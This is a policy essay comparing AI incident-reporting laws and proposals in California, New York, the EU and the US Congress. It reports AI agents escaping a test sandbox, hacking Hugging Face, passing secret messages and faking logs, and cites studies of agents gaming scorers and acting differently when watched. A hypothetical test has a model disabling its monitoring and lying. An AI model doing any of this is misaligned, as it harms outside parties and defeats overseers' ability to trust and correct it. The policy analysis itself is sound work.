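The exception is reasonable because without it, researchers studying deception would create a reportable incident every time they succeeded, and their employer might discourage the research. But a developer could find serious evidence of deception in such a test and still have no incident to report.

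The list does not include dangerous capabilities. Suppose a developer's biologists find that an unreleased model can guide a novice through making a deadly virus. The developer has no critical safety incident to report, because the model has not deceived anyone and no one has fallen ill.

### Deadlines, summaries and public reports

The law's reporting section, reprinted by Counsel Stack, requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

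The report can be very short. It must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more may amend the report but does not have to. Chemical companies, by contrast, must send EPA relevant follow-up results within 30 days. Unlike EPA's guidance on section 8(e), SB 53 does not specify whose knowledge counts as the company's.

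A large frontier developer must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. This is probably the most useful part of the law for misalignment, because a company's own staff may use a powerful model for months before the public can. But the developer writes the summary, and it has nothing to summarise if it has made no assessment. The virus finding might not belong in the summary either, since that danger comes mainly from outsiders using the model.

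When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators, according to Counsel Stack's section on transparency. A developer that released the model that could help make a virus would have to summarise the relevant assessment, but it would not have to publish anything about the result if it shelved the model or kept it for internal use.

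According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, the law sets no particular standards for these disclosures and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from published documents, but must generally describe and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

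The public cannot obtain incident reports or the summaries on internal use through a records request. Cal OES may share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From January 2027, it must also publish an anonymised annual report that combines information from the incidents it has reviewed. CalMatters points out that the public will therefore not learn which models were involved. Because the law covers so few developers, Cal OES may also have to leave out much of what happened to avoid identifying a company. Other developers would then struggle to learn from the incidents, just as surgeons struggled to learn about stapler malfunctions when the FDA kept most reports of them in a separate system.

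### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and said it was based on SB 53. CalMatters reported at the time that legislators would substantially rewrite the act in 2026, mostly to match California's language.

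Illinois followed in mid-2026 with SB 315, which KPMG (2026) describes as based on the other two laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute think tank, lists transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the main subjects of all three laws. The Illinois law differs mainly in requiring third-party evaluation, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

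The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A serious incident can involve a single death, serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU sets no minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion. CSIS concludes that the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any American state law.

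Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act, and the code adds reporting deadlines that depend on severity. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
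| SB 53 incident report | Mostly events, but also findings of certain kinds of deception | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Cal OES, or a suitable authority in urgent cases | Anonymised annual report from 2027 |
| SB 53 summary on internal use | The calendar, whatever the findings | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Cal OES | None |
| SB 53 transparency report | Release of a new or substantially modified model | On or before release | The public | In full, apart from redactions |
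| RAISE incident report | Mostly events, on the California model | 72 hours | New York's Department of Financial Services | Annual report by the state |
| EU serious-incident report | Events, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days under the code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | None required |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had given the agents a cybersecurity test to complete in a closed environment. Between June and July 2026, they exploited a software flaw to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face's systems, in effect to steal the answers to the test.

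METR, which investigated the incident with another research group, Redwood Research, reported that the agents worked together, leaving secret messages for one another and faking parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) places the OpenAI escape in late July, but METR and Redwood examined the period from June 26 to July 13, so late July is more likely when the public heard about it.

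The outside investigators published their report in late August. They needed OpenAI's permission to investigate, and OpenAI set limits. The investigation covered an 18-day window, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, praised the report but said that it left open what OpenAI knew and when.

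A mandatory report would have given the state a dated account to compare with later evidence, though it would not have answered all of those questions. Reuters has since linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell anyone about that incident, even if it knew at the time.

### Why the state said no report was due

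On August 10 an Assembly committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

For three of the four kinds of incident, this is hard to dispute. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, which rules out the provisions on stolen weights and loss of control, even though OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents. The agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer, which matches two of the three behaviours in the definition of catastrophic risk. But nothing suggests the harm approached 50 casualties or $1 billion.

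It is much less clear whether the provision on deception applies. Agents that fake their logs are deceiving the people who monitor them. SB 53 exempts deception during an evaluation only if the evaluation was designed to elicit it, and these agents were in an evaluation designed to measure hacking skill. OpenAI's duty to report would then depend on whether the agents' conduct demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

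Hundreds of agents had coordinated an attack on an outside company while concealing their activity, and the same abilities could do far more damage to a hospital or a power grid. But the agents were trying to get the answers to a test, and a break-in at one technology company is weak evidence that a model will soon help kill 50 people. A cautious lawyer would probably have advised OpenAI to report the incident, but the company could have declined in good faith.

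Snow also spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings, so the state may not have known about the faked logs, the evidence most relevant to this provision. Cal OES later defended the law's narrow scope to Mission Local, but Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the hearing, still says it is unclear whether the attack met the threshold.

In August, OpenAI became the first major AI company to ask for changes to SB 53, which it had originally opposed. According to Constantin, it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It defined serious incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

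The part of OpenAI's definition about training would change less than it appears to, because SB 53 already applies to a developer that has only started training a frontier model, and its incident form includes a question about internal use. Removing the injury requirement would matter more, because the definition would then cover the attack on Hugging Face. But it still requires danger to a third party, so a model that deceived its developer without threatening anyone else's systems would be reportable only under the existing rule on deception.

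### The same facts under other laws

If New York defines an incident the same way California does, its shorter deadline would have made no difference, because the developer would not have had to report this incident at all. The same is probably true of Illinois, because its law closely follows the other two.

The vetoed SB 1047 might well have covered the attack. It would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Such incidents included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of the developer's controls. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed the bill would have applied. The attack probably fits that list, though OpenAI could have argued that it did not demonstrably increase the risk of a much larger disaster. New York's legislature passed a similar definition of a reportable incident in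 June 2025, before the rewrite.

The European rules are the most likely to have required a report. Under the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI's best objection would be that the Act regulates models on the European market, whereas the company was testing these models internally. That objection would be weaker if the agents ran on a model version that Europeans could already use. The EU's AI Office would not have had to publish any report it received.

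The FDA's rule on device malfunctions covers faults that harmed no one but could injure someone if they happened again. Under a similar rule for AI, the state would have asked what the agents could do if they escaped again, even though no one was injured in July.

### The case for a narrow threshold

A spokesperson for Cal OES told Mission Local that the state did not mean SB 53 to cover every cyber incident at an AI company. AI companies face the same phishing emails and stolen passwords as everyone else, and the state would learn nothing about AI from reports of these. Most of the urgent reports that the FDA's cancer office received from drug trials were similarly uninformative.

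Supporters of the law can also say that legislators acted reasonably on what they knew. Eight members of Congress from California opposed SB 1047 in 2024, calling the risks behind it "hypothetical". Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said after the attack that they did not regret their position, and Khanna argued for federal regulation instead. Newsom's office says the state designed SB 53 so it could be updated as threats changed.

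Wiener replies that critics dismissed the risks as science fiction and that "we were right, and the critics were wrong". His criticism of the veto is fair with regard to the attack, but he also wrote SB 53 and accepted its narrower definition as a compromise. He could not have got a stricter law without the governor's signature.

The fear of too many reports looks exaggerated for such a small industry. Deaths are routine in trials of drugs for advanced cancer, but it is much less routine for AI agents to break out and attack outside companies. In its November announcement, California cited "dozens" of recent cases in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. EPA handles hundreds of chemical notices a year with the equivalent of about two full-time staff. AI incidents may take longer to assess, but a few dozen reports would not overwhelm a state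 agency.

A narrow threshold also fits poorly with the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on implementing SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks, so that governments neither act too early nor wait too long. The report recommends that California ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. If companies mostly have to report only after someone has been injured, much of that evidence will come too late.

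A wider duty could discourage developers from looking for escapes, just as it could discourage them from running tests. OpenAI's proposal partly addresses this by requiring developers to monitor their models, though the state would then need a way to check how well they do so.

### What California plans to change

The state has pursued OpenAI by older methods. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and issued a subpoena (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, 2026). In November he sued, accusing the company of making agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect" users (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). The lawsuit may eventually produce more documents than an incident report would have contained, but it began about four months after the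 attack.

In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting recommendations, released on November 18, include wider incident reporting, state safety standards, independent testing from training onwards, and a power to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). The governor's announcement does not specify which incidents developers would have to report or how quickly.

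Most of these recommendations would need legislation. Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) summarises AB 1, a bill introduced in December that would widen SB 53's definition of an incident to include the summer's loss-of-control incidents. Developers would have to report incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. They would also have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally. Cal OES could issue emergency orders, including orders to disclose information about an incident.

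A 24-hour deadline makes it much more important to define when a company has discovered an incident. OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May, but its staff may have taken weeks to understand it. If the deadline runs from the first odd log entry, developers will send the state many false alarms, but if it runs from the end of an investigation, a company can delay its report by investigating slowly. Drug makers handle a similar problem by reporting a serious case early and sending what they learn later. An AI law with a 24-hour deadline would also need to require a follow-up report, which SB 53 does not.

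Nobody outside the state government seems to know how many incident reports California has received. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the page where developers and the public can file reports, gives no figures. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan said that no frontier company had met the thresholds for an incident report when the law passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

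The annual report that begins in 2027 has to cover only incidents, and readers could not tell from a total of zero whether developers had withheld any. The summaries on internal use would be a better test of compliance, because each large developer must send them on a known schedule and Cal OES can tell when one is missing.

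## Proposals to report dangerous capabilities and misalignment before harm occurs

In June, Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would make developers report dangerous capabilities and misalignment even when nobody has been harmed, including many findings that California's law leaves out. Moran called it an early-warning mechanism, according to a Reuters story summarised by PYMNTS.

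The bill has made little visible progress. In July, LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) listed one sponsor, no amendments and a referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027, and Moran would then have to reintroduce it.

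### What developers would have to report

The Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to decide which models and developers the law covers, based on what the models can do or on other thresholds. Those developers would then have to report the following:

| Finding | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| A model tries to evade oversight, deceive its operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access | No minimum severity, but the bill excludes some behaviour in tests |
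| Someone steals a model's weights or makes a credible attempt to, or a model tries to copy them out itself | The model's own attempt apparently counts only outside a testing environment |
| A model could help with cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure | The help could pose serious risks to national security or public safety |
| A model could help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons | The same, and it must help people who would otherwise lack the ability |
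| A model can greatly speed up or automate AI research | It does so unprompted, and the developer has reason to think the implications could be serious |
| A near miss involving any of the above | Something other than the developer's safeguards prevented it |

The Secretary could add to the list by regulation.

The condition on AI research could exclude most of the relevant evidence. Engineers normally ask a model to write code or run experiments, so the model rarely acts "unprompted", even if it does much of the research.

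The definition of a near miss is also narrow. If a user gets most of the instructions for a nerve agent from a model but lacks the skill to follow them, the developer would have to report it, because only the user's lack of skill prevented a serious risk. If the developer's filter had blocked the last step, it would not count as a near miss, although the filter might fail next time. Voluntary federal guidance issued in October 2026 by the standards agency NIST and two security agencies is broader. It counts any event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a loss of control (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

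### When the seven days begin

A developer would have seven days to report after it "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has occurred, or less if there was an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The first report could be incomplete but would have to give the date of discovery. The developer would have to send important new information later, whereas SB 53 makes such follow-up reports optional.

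Unlike EPA's guidance for chemical companies, Moran's bill does not specify whose knowledge counts or mention what a developer should have known. A developer that never read its agents' logs could therefore discover an escape a year after it happened and still meet the reporting deadline.

Anthropic had a delay of this kind in 2026. One of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but Anthropic didn't notice until late September and told the police in early October. According to Hoefer, the police criticised the delay of about two months. Even if the bill had required Anthropic to report the tip, almost all of that time would have passed before the seven-day reporting period began. A shorter deadline would not have helped, but a duty to monitor might have.

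Testing does not always reveal misalignment either. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

### Three findings under the bill

Suppose a developer covered by the law tests an unreleased model by asking 40 novices to plan the steps for making a dangerous virus. Twenty can use the model, and the other 20 have only the internet. Experts judge that 14 of the novices with the model succeed, compared with 5 of those without it. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 1 per cent of the time.

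The developer would have to report this within seven days, even though the capability appeared in an experiment, because the exclusion for tests applies only to misbehaviour such as deception. Under SB 53 the developer would have no incident to report.

If 7 novices had succeeded with the model and 5 without it, the developer could reasonably say that it did not yet believe the model was dangerous. EPA tells chemical companies that preliminary results can be enough, but the bill contains no such instruction. The bill also does not specify whether a developer may take safeguards into account. If a model could help make a virus but refused almost every request to do so, the developer could argue that what matters is the help users can actually get. The Secretary's guidelines would have to settle both points and specify whether a developer reports a known capability once, for each new model,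 or after every test that confirms it.

In a second experiment, testers tell the model that they plan to replace it, and they leave it able to switch off its own monitoring. The model switches the monitoring off and lies about it. The developer would not have to report this if the test was designed to elicit such behaviour, the model was not in production deployment, and the behaviour was "not indicative of analogous behavior in deployment".

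This exclusion is narrower than California's, which covers any deception in a test designed to elicit it. But the last condition requires the developer to predict how the model will behave outside the test, and a developer that would rather not report can predict that the model won't misbehave there. EPA does not let chemical companies withhold an animal study on similar reasoning.

The prediction is also becoming harder to make, because models may behave differently when they know they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post, describes a quick experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In an environment that tempted the model to cheat, it took a shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by mentioning that the environment was part of a benchmark. The previous version's rate barely changed,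 from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one environment. If the effect is real, good behaviour in an obvious test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, and bad behaviour is more worrying because it occurred even though the model may have known it was being watched.

Finally, suppose the same model switches off its monitoring and lies about it while writing ordinary code for the developer's staff. The bill would require the developer to report this even if it caused no harm, because no test elicited the behaviour. SB 53 would require a report only if the behaviour also demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

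The attack on Hugging Face would probably have been reportable too, because OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access during a test of their hacking skill that was not designed to make them try to escape.

### Secrecy and the bar on using reports

The public could not obtain the reports through federal, state or local records laws. The Department of Commerce could share them with other federal agencies, including those in intelligence and law enforcement. The Secretary would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving a report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The bill's deadline for less urgent reports is 30 days, although a cross-reference, perhaps by mistake, applies it only to follow-up reports.

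Nobody could use a report as evidence in a civil or criminal case against the developer that filed it. Governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. But federal agencies could use a report to prevent or reduce a risk to national security or public safety, and the Secretary could use it to enforce the reporting duty itself. A plaintiff or prosecutor who learned of the same events independently could also still bring a case.

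These protections have a good purpose, which is to encourage candid reports. Hoefer points out that a candid report may explain what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it, and a plaintiff's lawyer would want the same information. Without protection, the developer's lawyers might cut the report to the legal minimum.

Protection could also make developers more willing to test. In the earlier example of a $1 million test with a 30 per cent chance of bad news, mandatory disclosure made testing unprofitable because a bad result cost the company $20 million. If it cost C million instead, the test would be worth:

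0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × C − 1 = 0.4 − 0.3C

Testing would therefore be worthwhile only if C was below about 1.3. That would require secrecy and legal protection to remove more than 90 per cent of the cost of a bad result. This is plausible if most of that cost comes from publicity and lawsuits, but not if the developer must delay a profitable model to fix the problem.

The bill's ban on regulating a developer on the basis of its own report is harder to justify. If the Commerce Department learned from a report that a model could help novices make a virus, the most useful response might be to stop the model's release. The developer could object that this was prohibited regulation, and the government could reply that it was preventing a risk to public safety, which the bill permits. The bill doesn't explain how to tell the two apart. The FDA, by contrast, may act on the adverse-event reports that drug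 companies send it.

### How the bill compares with section 8(e)

| | Section 8(e) | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Companies that make, import, process or distribute chemicals, and staff who understand the finding | Developers covered by the Secretary's regulations |
| Standard | Information that reasonably supports the conclusion of a substantial risk | A list of behaviours, capabilities and events |
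| Deadline | 30 days under EPA's guidance | 7 days |
| Publication | EPA's public database, without trade secrets | None |
| Use by the agency | EPA may restrict the chemical | No regulation of the developer, apart from the exceptions above |
| Maximum penalty | $25,000 a day in 1991 | $2 million for each day of a violation |

If a developer withheld a finding for as long as DuPont withheld its pregnancy data, the maximum penalty would be 7,204 × $2 million, or $14.4 billion. DuPont paid far less than its own maximum of $183.8 million, so the maximum is a poor predictor of what a developer would pay.

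The most important difference may be that Moran's bill has no equivalent of the safeguards for employees under section 8(e). An engineer who disagreed with a decision not to report a finding would have no personal duty to report it, no right to a written answer and no new protection for going to the government. The Secretary could inspect records and issue subpoenas, but would first need a reason to suspect that something was missing.

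### How many reports would arrive

The rule on deception and evasion has no minimum severity, so it could produce very many reports. Security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives an idea of the scale. It measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal 2026).

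At those rates, 100,000 runs would produce 800 episodes for the first model and 4,100 for the second. A popular coding agent might complete that many runs in a day.

These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because everyday work may offer fewer chances to cheat than Gray Swan's 25 scenarios. The estimates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 had the same 4.1 per cent rate as Fable 5.2, but its confidence interval ran from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, or from 1,200 to 7,800 episodes in 100,000 runs. Some cheating would fall outside the bill's list. In one scenario, an agent freed up disk space by deleting a file that another team was using, which was careless and harmful but did not necessarily deceive anyone.

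The definition of cheating can affect the reported rate more than the choice of model does. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) contrasts two results. A NIST review found cheating in 0.3 per cent of logs from a cybersecurity benchmark, while a new audit of 22 models found it in 37.1 per cent of successful runs. The two figures have different denominators, so they can't be compared directly. But if each developer used its own definition, one could file a hundred times as many reports as another without having a worse model.

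Lawmakers could require a report for every episode, for every distinct pattern of behaviour, or only for severe episodes. Suppose the first model's 800 episodes fall into 12 patterns, the second model's 4,100 episodes fall into 20, and 1 episode in 100 is severe. The last column is based on the seven hours of staff time that EPA budgets for a chemical notice, although an AI report might take longer.

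| What triggers a report | 0.8% model | 4.1% model | Agency staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every episode | 800 | 4,100 | 5,600 or 28,700 hours |
| Each new pattern | 12 | 20 | 84 or 140 hours |
| Each severe episode | 8 | 41 | 56 or 287 hours |

Reporting every episode would take about 3 or 14 people a full year for each 100,000 runs. Most of the reports would be nearly identical, and the important ones would be easy to miss.

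If developers report by pattern, the number of reports depends on how many different things go wrong, not on how much people use the model. According to Hoefer, an Anthropic model that was meant to practise on a copy of a government visa form found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications. That would require 20 reports if each episode were reported separately, but only one if they were reported as a pattern. However, the developer decides what counts as a pattern and could classify a dangerous new behaviour as part of a harmless existing pattern. Each report would therefore need examples, the number of episodes and the total number of runs. The FDA lacks a comparable total when it tries to calculate a rate of harm from adverse-event reports. A developer could also be required to file again if the rate doubled or the behaviour appeared in a new kind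 of work.

Reporting only severe episodes gives the agency the most urgent cases, but it relies on the developer to judge severity. It also misses small signs that matter when taken together. Faisal describes Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment. An agency that received only severe cases would not see the earlier cheating.

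The best rule would probably combine the two, with an immediate report for each severe episode and a regular table of patterns and counts. In the example, this would mean at most 20 reports (140 hours of work) for one model and 61 (427 hours) for the other. To define severity, lawmakers could borrow from the October guidance, which defines a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and compromises its operator's controls. The definition applies whether or not anyone outside the company is affected, but it excludes misbehaviour directed mainly by an attacker, so jailbreaks would need a separate rule.

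### What experts and developers have asked for

Proposals to tell the government about bad test results are older than Moran's bill. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to give the federal government their safety test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Hoefer notes that researchers had also argued for years that AI governance should learn from accidents and near misses. More recently, GovAI, a think tank, recommended that reporting rules cover near misses and encourage early, candid reports.

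The 2025 California report by Bommasani and colleagues was more cautious. It recommended a government-run reporting system, mandatory for developers and voluntary for users, that would start with a narrow list of tangible harms and could expand later. The narrow list would have limited the number of reports, but a list of harms does not cover a capability that nobody has used yet. The report dealt with capabilities mainly through public transparency about developers' testing.

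In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress to require developers to test their models and have an independent evaluator review the results. Quartz reported that developers would have to publish summaries of their results, and that the government could block or delay a dangerous model. The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. Quartz's account does not mention a duty to report a bad finding immediately. A finding might therefore reach the government only with the next set of test results, although developers would have less freedom to avoid testing.

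OpenAI's request that September was closer to Moran's bill. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that the company wanted clear rules on incident reporting, mandatory monitoring for misalignment, and prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. Monitoring would fill the largest gap in the bill, because a developer has to notice misbehaviour before it can report it. The Next Web objects that large developers already do everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply.

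Reporting itself should not be a heavy burden for companies that can afford to train frontier models, especially if they report by pattern. Monitoring and evaluation cost much more. Rep. Moran's office says the bill avoids unnecessary burdens, and it does direct the Secretary to minimise duplication and ambiguity. But much of the ambiguity comes from phrases in the bill itself, such as "materially enable" and "important software", which a cautious developer and a reluctant one could read very differently. EPA had the same trouble with "substantial risk" and is still revising its guidance almost fifty years later.

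Another criticism is that developers' accounts may mislead regulators. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that self-serving hype about the Hugging Face breach steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. A developer that describes its model as frighteningly capable is also advertising it. This is a reason to require developers to submit logs and test data with a report, so that the agency can check their interpretation.

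### Federal reports and state laws

Moran's bill does not override state AI laws, so a developer might have to report the same event to the federal government, California and New York under different definitions. The bill's bar on using reports could still hinder state regulators. California, for example, could not use the information in a federal report to regulate the developer. If the developer had sent the same facts to California under SB 53, the state would have a good argument that it had obtained them independently, but it might have to win that argument in court.

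*Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* (Grande, 2026) describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks but stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. A single national rule would save developers from filing several versions of a report. But the only frontier AI reporting laws now in force in the United States are state laws, and replacing them with a weak federal law could leave the public with less information. Anthropic wants state rules to stand unless Congress passes something at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own proposal. OpenAI supports some state laws as a model for Congress, but says federal experts should handle highly technical reviews and national security.

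Other bills in Congress are less demanding. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026) would have NIST run a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Moran and the Democrat Ted Lieu proposed in July after the attack on Hugging Face, would require incident reports and let the government shut systems down, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill* (2026).

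### Findings that are dangerous to publish

Some findings would help attackers if they became public. In 2026, while testing unreleased models, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when" (Anthropic, 2026). They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so no software patch can remove them, but they do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had originally intended.

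VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told two federal bodies about their progress toward breaking a form of encryption. These were the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government systems, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared China would steal it. The government and the companies kept the matter secret for months.

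The public warning was confusing. On December 2 the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but a statement it issued the same day with two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both statements can be true, since a serious weakness may take years to exploit, but few readers could have worked that out. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the danger while cryptocurrencies plunged.

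Moran's bill would probably have required a report, because the models could help with attacks on widely used digital infrastructure. But the companies apparently told the government without being forced to, so the dispute is mainly over what the government did next rather than over reporting. VandeHei says the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models is "like a secret regulatory regime", but also regards its handling of the encryption findings as smart and proactive. Reuters reported that labs had paused cryptography research under pressure from the NSA. The agency later denied, on December 8, that it was slowing technology down, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement while the requests and the findings remain secret.

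The case for withholding the details is strong because anyone who knew the method could try to read intercepted messages before banks and hospitals had replaced their encryption. But two companies found such weaknesses separately, so a foreign laboratory could find them too, and secrecy probably helps for only a limited time. The joint statement itself cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

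Different people also need different amounts of detail. Government cryptographers need to see the method so they can check the claim. A bank needs to know which algorithms are affected and how urgently to replace them, but the joint statement doesn't name any. Naming them would tell attackers where to look, though it would reveal much less than publishing the method would. Everyone else mainly needs a consistent account of how serious the danger is and what to do about it.

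The NSA has the expertise to assess such a finding, but it also has an interest in keeping the finding secret, because a weakness that threatens American banks may help the agency read foreign messages. Moran's bill would also send every report to the Commerce Department, whose standards agency, NIST, is responsible for replacing weak encryption. The bill would not stop the NSA and Commerce from agreeing to stay silent, and it sets no deadline for warning anyone outside government. Researchers who find software flaws commonly give the maker about 90 days before they publish. A similar limit for AI findings could require the government to issue a warning by a fixed date or explain to Congress why it needs longer.

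That warning need not include the method. Withholding the method matters even more for the virus finding, because people cannot replace their immune systems the way a bank can replace its encryption. The experimental details might have to stay secret permanently, but the government could still tell the public that the model had the capability and whether the developer had released the model.

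## Registering AI safety tests and reporting every result

A developer that must report dangerous capabilities still decides which of its test results to rely on, and it may have dozens. Before a release, it can train several versions of a model and test each one with different prompts, tools, numbers of attempts and scoring rules. It then publishes a safety report, often called a system card, on the version it releases, and readers can't tell how many other results there were.

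Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 50 per cent or more on a virology test. Its model would average 52 per cent over many tests, but single results scatter around that figure with a standard deviation of 4 points. One test has about a 31 per cent chance of coming out below 50. If the company runs five independent tests, the chance that at least one falls below 50 is:

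1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 84%

The low result can end up in the report without anyone lying, because the engineers may believe that its settings were the most realistic. But if the company published all five results, their average would be above 50 about 87 per cent of the time.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of this kind involves a popularity ranking, not safety tests. On the website Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models, and the votes produce a public ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on the leaderboard for models that handle images.

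To measure the advantage, the team entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

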